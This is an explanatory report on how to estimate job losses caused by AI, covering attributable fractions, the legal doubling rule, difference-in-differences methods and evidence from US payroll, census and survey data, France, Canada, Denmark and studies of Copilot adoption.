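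The rule is a very poor way to count victims. Of the 300,000 workers in affected jobs, 6,000 would lose their jobs without AI. If the ratio is 1.9, there are 11,400 job losses, of which 5,400 are excess, but under the rule none of these workers count as victims. If the ratio is 2.1, there are 12,600 job losses, of which 6,600 are excess, but all 12,600 workers count as victims. Kozinski conceded in a footnote that there would be injustice on both sides of the line, and thought it unavoidable when courts must rely on probabilities alone.

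Senator Orrin Hatch proposed an alternative in the 1980s for people with cancers that radiation might have caused. Everyone who was exposed and fell ill would receive the attributable fraction of full compensation. Under the same rule, with a ratio of 1.5, each of the 9,000 people who lost affected jobs would get a third of a full award. The total would equal full compensation for the 3,000 excess losses, although every individual payment would be too high or too low.

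Neither Hatch's scheme nor the doubling rule solves the problem of harms brought forward. The soldiers' ratio is 24/18, or 1.33, so under the doubling rule none of them would win, even if radiation gave every one of them leukaemia five years early. Greenland and Robins conclude that using the excess fraction as the probability of causation is biased against the person suing. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (2004) illustrates the problem with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early because of the exposure, and that person's twin dies later but still within the study. The other exposed person and their twin both survive the study. The risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though the exposure caused one person's early death.

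Kozinski wrote that a ratio below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". This is easier to defend for birth defects, because a baby either has the defect at birth or does not, and the date hardly matters. It's wrong for leukaemia or a lost job, where the date matters. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, treats the fraction as a minimum. A ratio above 2 then makes causation more likely than not, if the ratio is sound and the claimant resembles the people in the study. A ratio below 2 doesn't by itself show whether causation is likely.

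The proviso about resemblance can also help a claimant. Kozinski gave the example of a birth defect for which smoking has a ratio of 1.5 and drinking one of 1.8. A woman who smoked but never drank could compare smokers with non-smokers among women who did not drink, and might find a ratio above 2. A payroll clerk at a firm with full order books could similarly argue that the ratio for all clerks, many of them at failing firms, is too low for her. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, a course for law students, warn that courts sometimes misuse such statistics, and devote much of their chapter on individual cases to how a person may differ from a study's average. A national count does not need this refinement, because researchers can estimate the excess for the group without deciding about anyone in it.

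### Can the fractions be used for jobs?

The simplest objection to using attributable fractions for jobs is that "AI" covers too many different things. Rothman and Greenland find even "smoking" too vague for a causal statement, because it leaves out what people smoked, whether it had a filter, how often and how deeply they inhaled, and for how long. "AI" is vaguer still. It includes a program that drafts a clerk's emails, one that answers every customer without a clerk, and a plan to buy either next year. The choice of counterfactual also matters. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) notes that comparing a drug with a placebo measures a different effect from comparing it with an existing drug. Similarly, a firm without a chatbot may have a call centre in another country, or older software that also replaced staff.

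Epidemiologists found that smoking killed people even though "smoking" was vaguely defined. Their early risk ratios were averages over whatever people smoked at the time. A risk ratio for AI would likewise be an average over the ways firms use it in the year studied, and would go out of date as those uses change. Researchers can also narrow the definition, for example to firms that let a program answer customers without staff. The attributable fraction then applies only to that use, not to AI as a whole.

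AI may also save jobs, such as by keeping a struggling firm in business. Suppose it ended 4,000 affected jobs in the workforce of one million and saved 1,000. The excess would still be 3,000 and the ratio 1.5. The formula gives a net figure whenever a cause also prevents some harm, so anyone using it has to call the result net or find separate evidence of the jobs saved.

People who were never hired need a separate calculation, because the risk of job loss applies only to people who have a job. The equivalent for graduates would be the risk of still lacking a suitable job after a year, compared between fields of study that AI affects more and fields it affects less. This is feasible, but it gives a share of graduates' failed job searches, which cannot be added to a share of job losses.

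The most serious objection is that one worker's loss can affect another's, while standard methods assume it does not. Höfler gives the example of influenza, where vaccinating some people also protects others. Workers compete for the same posts and firms for the same customers, so job losses are probably more like influenza than lung cancer in this respect. Suppose 700 of the 14,000 people who lost "other" jobs did so because their employers had lost business to rivals with AI. Without AI, the risk in those jobs would have been 1.9 percent. If that was also the underlying risk in affected jobs, AI caused 3,300 losses there and 700 elsewhere, a total of 4,000, or 17 percent of all losses. The measured risk ratio is still 1.5, so Levin's formula still gives 13 percent.

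The error can also go the other way. If firms that save money with AI spend it on builders and caterers, they protect jobs in the comparison group, and the ratio makes AI look more harmful than it is for workers as a whole. Epidemiologists who study vaccines partly solve this problem by comparing whole villages or towns instead of neighbours, so that most of the spillover stays inside one unit. For jobs, the units would be local labour markets. There are far fewer of these than there are workers, which makes the estimates less precise, and some competition would still cross their boundaries, including competition from firms abroad.

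## Comparing exposed jobs with less exposed jobs

A risk ratio for AI misleads if people in affected jobs would have fared worse than everyone else anyway. Records from before generative AI can help correct for this by letting researchers compare changes in how the two groups fared instead of levels. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change in an affected group. In studies of AI and jobs, the affected group is usually people in exposed jobs, and the comparison group is people of the same age in other jobs.

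### A worked example

Suppose a country counts its workers just before ChatGPT's release and again almost four years later.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed jobs | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| Aged 22–25, other jobs | 100,000 | 108,000 | +8% |
| Older, exposed jobs | 400,000 | 420,000 | +5% |
| Older, other jobs | 600,000 | 660,000 | +10% |

Among young workers, the difference-in-differences is −10 − 8, or −18 percentage points. Among older workers, employment also grew 5 points more slowly in exposed jobs than in other jobs, so something may have slowed growth in exposed jobs for workers of all ages. The triple difference allows for this by subtracting the older workers' gap from the young workers' gap, which gives −18 − (−5), or −13 points.

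Each calculation implies a different number of missing jobs. If young people's employment in exposed jobs should have grown by 8 percent, to 108,000, then 18,000 jobs are missing. If it should have grown by 5 points less, or 3 percent, to 103,000, then 13,000 are missing. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by only 10,000, from 100,000 to 90,000.

The estimate of 18,000 assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally fast in exposed and other jobs. The triple difference relaxes this assumption by allowing exposed jobs to do worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a slump in banking, as long as those reasons hold back young and older workers equally. But if AI caused the 5-point gap among older workers, the triple difference subtracts part of AI's effect. And if AI made experienced staff more valuable, so that employers kept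 more of them, the triple difference counts their gain as a loss for young workers.

Researchers can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened to both groups without AI. They can check whether the groups followed similar trends before AI arrived, but something else that happened at the same time as AI's arrival could still have made those trends diverge later.

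Like attributable fractions, both methods assume that AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose that without AI, 4,000 of the young people now in other jobs would have had exposed jobs. Employment in other jobs would then have grown by only 4 percent. Applying that rate to exposed jobs gives 104,000, so the true shortfall is 14,000 jobs instead of 18,000.

### Payroll records

The best-known estimate comes from three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at US firms. They followed a fixed set of these firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure ratings.

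Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of jobs fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate, every 100 young workers in it would have become 110 instead of 89. That 19 percent shortfall is the study's headline figure. It compares only young workers, with older workers as a check. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent, in line with less exposed jobs.

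The 19 percent is a relative gap, and the share of jobs lost is much smaller. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline. Employment across all ages grew by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job displacement.

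They also found that young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Most of the people who make up the 19 percent therefore never had the job in question. Base pay changed little with exposure, but ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

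On the simpler measure the study now uses, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier versions led with 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm. Comparing 13 percent with 19 percent would therefore wrongly suggest that the gap grew by half in a year.

### Census records

Government data show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on administrative records linking workers to employers. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state, classing an industry as exposed if its staff mostly do exposed work. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent (12.4 percent according to Meng and Chen) in the most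 exposed fifth of these state industries and held steady in less exposed ones.

Hiring fell immediately, and that drop accounts for most of the decline. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025. Tucker attributes the recovery to the smaller number of people employed. For example, a firm that used to have 100 young workers and hire 20 a year has the same 20 percent rate if it now has 85 and hires 17.

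Tucker found the link between exposure and weaker youth employment in most sectors of the economy, so it was not due to a few technology companies alone. The triple-difference results were less clear. They gave some evidence that young workers' prospects in exposed industries had begun to change around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT, although hiring to replace workers who left still dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released.

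### Weaker evidence in household surveys

Both sources of records leave some workers out. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more staff in exposed jobs, and records from a fixed set of firms miss jobs that moved to new firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their figures with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind youth employment in the least exposed fifth by about 13 percentage points in the payroll data and by 2 in the survey. The survey gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

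The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed occupations did somewhat worse in the payroll sample but much better in the survey. Part of the disagreement may arise because the Census Bureau changed how it weights respondents in 2024. Without weights, the survey's overall gap is 5 points instead of 2. The payroll study is therefore better evidence about office-based industries than about the whole economy.

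Meng and Chen looked for the gap in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They measured changes in logarithms, which researchers can add and subtract without the distortions of percentages. Their triple difference for July 2025 to September 2026, compared with the first ten months of 2022 and using 30- to 49-year-olds as the older group, was −0.127, a fall of about 12 percent.

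In this survey, the number of young people in exposed jobs stayed about the same. Young people's employment in other jobs grew by about 8 percent, and older workers' employment grew by about 9 percent in exposed jobs and 4 percent in others. The triple difference comes entirely from growth that did not happen in young people's exposed jobs, so reporting it as a 12 percent loss of those jobs would be wrong.

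The estimate also shrinks to −0.020, or 2 percent, and is too small to distinguish from zero when Meng and Chen give equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month. To see how weighting can matter this much, suppose one occupation employs 50,000 young people and shrinks by a fifth, while nine others employ 1,000 each and stay the same. Total employment falls by 17 percent, but the average occupation shrinks by only 2 percent.

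For a count of people, the total is the better guide, because each lost job counts the same whatever the size of the occupation. The smaller figure still matters, because it means the survey gives little sign of decline in the typical exposed occupation. But equal weighting also gives more influence to small groups, which a household survey measures badly. When Meng and Chen weighted the Census Bureau's employer records in the same way, the national estimate barely changed, from −0.168 to −0.162.

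### France and Canada

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a post published by the French central bank, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen since the end of 2022, especially in occupations where generative AI can most easily do the work or help with it. Employers have also ended fewer contracts. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

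The French press put a number on the result. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people, while the headline of Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) says that AI destroys 75,000 permanent contracts a year. A fall in new contracts doesn't measure the number of jobs lost, because employers may also end fewer contracts. If they sign 75,000 fewer and end 50,000 fewer, employment falls by 25,000. Rahmoune's headline also states as fact that AI was the cause, which a comparison of occupations cannot establish without ruling out other causes.

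Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, a November 2026 report on the news site Head Topics. Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people into jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link*, another study of Canada's young workers, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in unemployment to weak hiring and finds that layoffs have stayed fairly low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that hiring fell without a rise in dismissals in exposed American jobs. If this pattern can occur across a whole youth labour market, it is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

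### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the gap, the gap should not have appeared before the tools were released. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), a US public radio report, the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release and concludes that something else was responsible.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. It uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of receiving unemployment benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than, for example, construction workers. This advantage shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk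 in the most exposed occupations started rising months before the release and levelled off soon after it.

These records miss most of the people in the payroll study, because a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer hires and no extra departures, so they would not expect claims to rise. Frank and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the records and also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same point after graduation, and this decline also began before ChatGPT. But recent classes were also short of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem for graduates.

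*Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, adds evidence from job advertisements. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI models and has an interest in the answer. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. Among the young software engineers and customer service workers highlighted in the first version of the payroll study, almost half of the decline in employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not offer companies a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees until that August, and few large firms could have rebuilt their work around a chatbot in the half year after ChatGPT's release.

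Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can make it look as if employers are singling out young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while younger workers age into every other group and replenish it. Consistent with this, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

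The Stanford economists concede part of the timing objection in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They compared young people in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as a loss of customers. In this comparison, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. This later date fits the arrival of corporate AI tools much better. Wang and colleagues likewise found that employers began shifting their advertisements away from exposed jobs only after the third quarter of 2023. However, advertisements for senior posts adjusted before those for junior ones, the reverse of what we would expect if AI were mainly displacing entry-level work.

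The concession weakens the headline figure of 19 percent, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure it from November 2022, so it includes the early decline. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they also report that after they improved their data, the firm-level estimates supporting the later start still point in the same direction but depend more on how they set up the calculation.

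They have a stronger answer to the suggestion that exposed jobs were only returning to normal after a pandemic boom. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, youth employment grew about 13 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth has since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and about 17 of those points were lost after late 2022, when the two groups were roughly back where they had started. The end of the boom explains why the decline began before ChatGPT, but not why it continued for more than three years after the boom was over.

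### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, at about the time vacancies in exposed occupations peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet think the rate increases explain most of the pattern. They argue that information, finance and professional services are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

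Frank and colleagues tested the idea on their unemployment records by letting the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's rate. They found that a rate of 5 percent would by itself remove most of the advantage that exposed occupations normally have. With this adjustment, knowing whether a month came after ChatGPT's release added almost nothing to the prediction, although the release seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations when the adjustment was left out.

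That is good evidence that a simple before-and-after comparison can make the effects of monetary policy look like effects of AI. It is weaker evidence that monetary policy is the cause, because the interest rate rose quickly in 2022 and stayed high for a long time, so it would correlate with almost anything that changed that year and did not change back.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. They use estimates from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation has responded to changes in monetary policy. When they adjust for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrows only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Iscenko and Curto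 Millet cite the same study to argue the opposite, because it also found that monetary shocks do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

The disagreement is hard to settle with that measure. It describes the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, so it may miss how the interest rate increases of 2022 affected software firms and banks. It also has no separate estimates for young workers.

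Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. High rates can slow hiring for some time after they peak, but it would be odd for their effect to keep growing through mid-2026.

Tucker's estimate is the most useful because it gives the share of the decline that interest rates could explain. Using unexpected changes in monetary policy, Tucker found that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment in exposed industries by mid-2025. A quarter of the 12.4 percent fall is 3.1 percentage points, which leaves at least 9.3 points for all other causes, including AI. Tucker also found no sign that monetary policy could explain how quickly hiring fell.

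A related objection is that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that their estimate for young workers hardly changes when they exclude computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

### Education and remote work

The payroll gap shrinks most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Among firms followed from 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Among firms followed from 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

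This result has two possible explanations. Exposed jobs may have suffered because they employ graduates. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or there may be too many of them. In that case, education is a confounder and the smaller figures are better. Alternatively, AI may be good at what colleges teach, such as writing and analysis from documented knowledge. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect of AI, and the larger figures would be better. Payroll records can't distinguish between these explanations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

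Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to graduates. Among workers up to the age of 30, exposed jobs also did worse than others in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that growth in young adults' employment rates has lagged behind that of other workers at every level of education. But this broader weakness is also a reason for caution about blaming AI, since it includes young people whose work AI can hardly affect.

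Remote work is a rival explanation because many exposed jobs can be done at home, and a manager may hesitate to hire a beginner whom nobody in the office can train. According to Axios, economists at the New York Fed concluded that the rise of remote work has "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties, though they thought generative AI might matter more in future. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how often employers in each occupation advertise remote work, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who compiled those figures, found in their own data that remote work explains much more of the link between exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll records and still found an effect of exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from the data, as Lambert and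 Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements.

### The same gap in 2001 and 2008

Young workers usually do badly when hiring slows. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes their recent difficulties to slower hiring, since new entrants depend on vacancies while people who already have jobs can stay put. Comparing exposed young workers with other young workers removes only part of this effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people first enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring slowdown reduces employment more among the exposed young workers in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

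Meng and Chen tested the business-cycle explanation by looking for the gap at times when AI could not have caused it. They followed the industries now counted as most exposed to generative AI through the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths. The data cover the 21 states with records for both of those periods and for the recent one, which runs from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. The table gives changes in the logarithm of employment, so −0.143 is a fall of about 13 percent.

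| | 2001 downturn | 2008–09 downturn | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Gap among the young | −0.170 | −0.169 | −0.225 |
| Gap among older workers | −0.003 | +0.024 | −0.047 |
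| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The three triple differences are almost the same, although generative AI did not exist in the first two periods. An economist applying the method in 2004 or 2011 would have found that young workers in "AI-exposed" industries had fallen about 16 to 18 percent behind.

In both recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment seems to have risen a little. The gap among young workers is also larger this time, at −0.225, or about 20 percent. That is close to the payroll study's 19 percent, although the ages, employers and dates differ. The triple difference is smaller because older workers in exposed industries have also fallen behind those in other industries. If AI caused that too, the triple difference subtracts some of AI's effect, and the resemblance to earlier downturns comes partly from the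 method.

Because the recent period did not include a recession, Meng and Chen calculated the same triple difference for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the 2007–2009 recession. Nearly all the results lay between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent result, −0.178, is well outside that range, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain it. A hiring slump without mass layoffs is a better explanation, because it would harm people looking for a first job and spare those who already have one, which is roughly the pattern in the recent column.

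They also tested whether exposure to AI was the right way to divide the industries by shuffling the "exposed" labels at random 999 times and recalculating the gap each time. Almost no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one when any industry could receive any label, but about 12 percent did when labels could move only between industries in the same broad sector. Much of the gap may therefore reflect which sectors did badly, such as information or finance, more than which industries within them are most exposed to AI.

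These results weaken one of the Stanford economists' main replies. They argue that interest rates, education and remote work would not produce the decline they found, which affects young workers but spares experienced ones, and occurs mainly where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to help with them. But the age pattern is an ordinary feature of downturns. In 2001 and 2008, exposed industries also lost ground among young workers and hardly any among older ones.

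The contrast between automating and assisting is harder to attribute to causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to distinguish the two. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use, while assisting use made no clear difference. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. If jobs that are easy to automate are also hurt more by high interest rates, as Zens and colleagues found for earlier decades, part of the contrast could come from monetary policy.

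Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not directly check whether the firms that stopped hiring young people were the ones that had started using AI, because the firms in their payroll records are anonymous. They compared states instead and found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most.

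## Comparing employers that adopt AI with those that do not

Some researchers can see which employers use AI, and they compare staffing at those firms with staffing at other firms. The Stanford economists can't see this because their payroll records are anonymous.

Adoption is closer to the cause than an exposure score is, since an employer without AI cannot have replaced its own staff with it. Two accountants get the same exposure score even if one's employer has bought AI for everyone and the other's has banned it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which asked workers which tasks they use generative AI for, finds that exposure scores explain only part of the differences in use. Employers with similar staff also make different choices. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that in Denmark, firm characteristics such as age,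 size and productivity explain only 1.3 percent of the variation, within an occupation, in whether employers encourage chatbots.

Employers choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons may also affect hiring. Suppose adopters would have expanded their software teams by 10 percent without AI, and other firms by 4 percent. If AI reduces the adopters' growth to 6 percent, they still grow 2 points more than the others, which hides the 4-point reduction. If struggling firms instead buy AI to save money, the comparison overstates the harm, because they would have cut staff anyway. Difference-in-differences removes this bias only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Such differences between groups can be large. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encourage use earn about 9 percent more than comparable workers, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT.

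### How researchers detect adoption

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched 199 million US job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to pick out adverts seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025. By this measure, 10,433 of 281,111 firms (3.7 percent) were adopters, though these firms employ 16 percent of the staff in the sample.

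Job adverts don't reveal AI use at firms that buy a ready-made product and train their existing staff, or at firms where employees use chatbots on their own initiative. These firms are counted in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. Some of the adverts also come from consultancies that install AI for clients. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger measured the share of job descriptions on LinkedIn profiles that mention generative AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, this share rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopting firms and 0.7 points elsewhere. The adverts therefore reflect a real difference in AI use, although fewer than half of the jobs on these profiles have any description.

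In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) used sales records to identify when firms first bought GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their sample is 5,425 large, software-intensive firms, 62 percent of which had bought Copilot by June 2025. They count a firm as an adopter from its first paid seat, even if only a few of its programmers have one. The records leave out competing products and tools that programmers pay for themselves.

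With Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and received about 25,000 answers from 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 6 percent said it was forbidden. Workers can misunderstand company policy, but colleagues' answers agreed closely. The survey does not record the month in which each person started.

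Worker surveys also show that the line between employers that adopt AI and those that do not is blurred. Among workers whose employers had done nothing about chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use but provided no tools or training, 18 percent used one daily. The Danish comparison is therefore between employers whose workers use chatbots more and employers whose workers use them less. Company surveys usually question executives, who may know little about how much workers in either group use chatbots.

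### Slower junior hiring in the United States

Hosseini and Lichtinger followed 65 million workers through their LinkedIn profiles from 2015 to early 2025. Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to non-adopters within six quarters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

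The cause was slower hiring. From 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implies they otherwise would have, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall in hiring of about 80 percent from an earlier average of 5.06 junior hires. That average appears to cover all the firms in the sample, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter over the whole period, roughly half of them juniors, so hiring four fewer is a fall closer to 25 percent.

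Adopters also differ from other firms by industry, which could affect the comparison. About half of them are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of the others. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed each industry its own trends for junior and senior staff and still found a 9 percent fall. They also tested whether unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021 had affected junior staff more at future adopters, and found no sign that they had. This is reassuring, but interest rates rose much more in 2022 than in those years.

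The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of these firms had posted an AI advert. The main estimate treats a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if its first AI advert appeared in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over. If so, people missed out on work because of AI before the firms had adopted it. But any other shock that hit this kind of firm in early 2023 would produce the same pattern.

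They therefore also aligned firms by the date of their first AI advert. Junior employment showed no significant difference before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that the decline is connected to adoption, though a firm may start using AI well before or after it advertises.

### No difference among Danish workplaces

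Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly employment records up to December 2024 and found that the losses were not concentrated in workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Total hours, hiring and departures changed no differently in those workplaces than in others, even where employers also provided chatbots and training.

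The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of staff at workplaces that encourage AI use, relative to other workplaces. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage use, so adoption would lower the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points. Adoption could therefore explain nearly a quarter of the fall, although Humlum and Vestergaard call the part it could explain a small fraction.

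This result conflicts with the American one, and imprecision does not explain the difference. Early-career workers made up about 8 percent of Danish staff in these occupations, so a 9 percent fall would have lowered their share by about 0.7 points, twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish data. The studies also classify workers differently, one by age and experience and the other by the seniority of their posts, but that probably does not fully explain the difference.

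The finding on total employment is weaker than it sounds, because Humlum and Vestergaard rule out only changes in hours of more than 2 percent. According to Meng and Chen, American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working time. If Danish workers saved a similar share and employers cut jobs in proportion, employment would fall by about 2 percent, which the study could barely detect. Workers in these exposed occupations probably save more time than average, but those in the comparison workplaces save time too. Among Danish users, 85 percent say they spend the saved time on other tasks, which would explain why their employers have not needed fewer people.

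### Opposite results for Copilot

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, by Matthew Baird and colleagues (2026), links LinkedIn and GitHub data. Firms that adopted Copilot were about 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. Their new hires had about 5 percent more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills.

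Raymond and Dillon's simplest comparison points the same way, with firms employing 1.8 percent more software engineers after buying Copilot. But these firms' engineering teams were already growing before they bought it. To separate Copilot's effect from that growth, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms had to review their contracts for GitHub Enterprise, a code-management platform that is not itself an AI tool. GitHub and the firms had set these dates before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. A review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with early reviews tended to buy it earlier, whether or not they were growing.

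Within 12 months, a review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points and lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087, which is a fall in hiring of about 8 percent. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall came from the roughly one in five firms that bought Copilot because of the review. Dividing 0.087 by 0.193 gives a fall of 0.45 in the logarithm for those firms, or 36 percent in hiring (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 65 percent). Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45 percent, and Raymond and Dillon detected no change in departures.

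The method fails if contract reviews affect hiring other than through the AI purchase, for example by prompting managers to cut the whole technology budget. The result also describes only firms whose purchase depended on the date of the review. It is still better evidence about cause than the positive association, because the method accounts for growth that came before the purchase.

The larger increases at firms with wider Copilot use do not rule out selection, because an expanding firm would buy more seats and hire more engineers. Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with one of Baird's co-authors, nevertheless treats them as evidence against selection. Baird has said that the effects are specific to the early-adoption period.

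A 36 percent fall in hiring reduces headcount by a much smaller percentage. If a firm with 100 engineers hires its usual 15 in a year and 12 leave, it ends the year with 103. If it hires only 10, it ends with 98. A researcher comparing headcount after one year would see a difference of about 5 percent.

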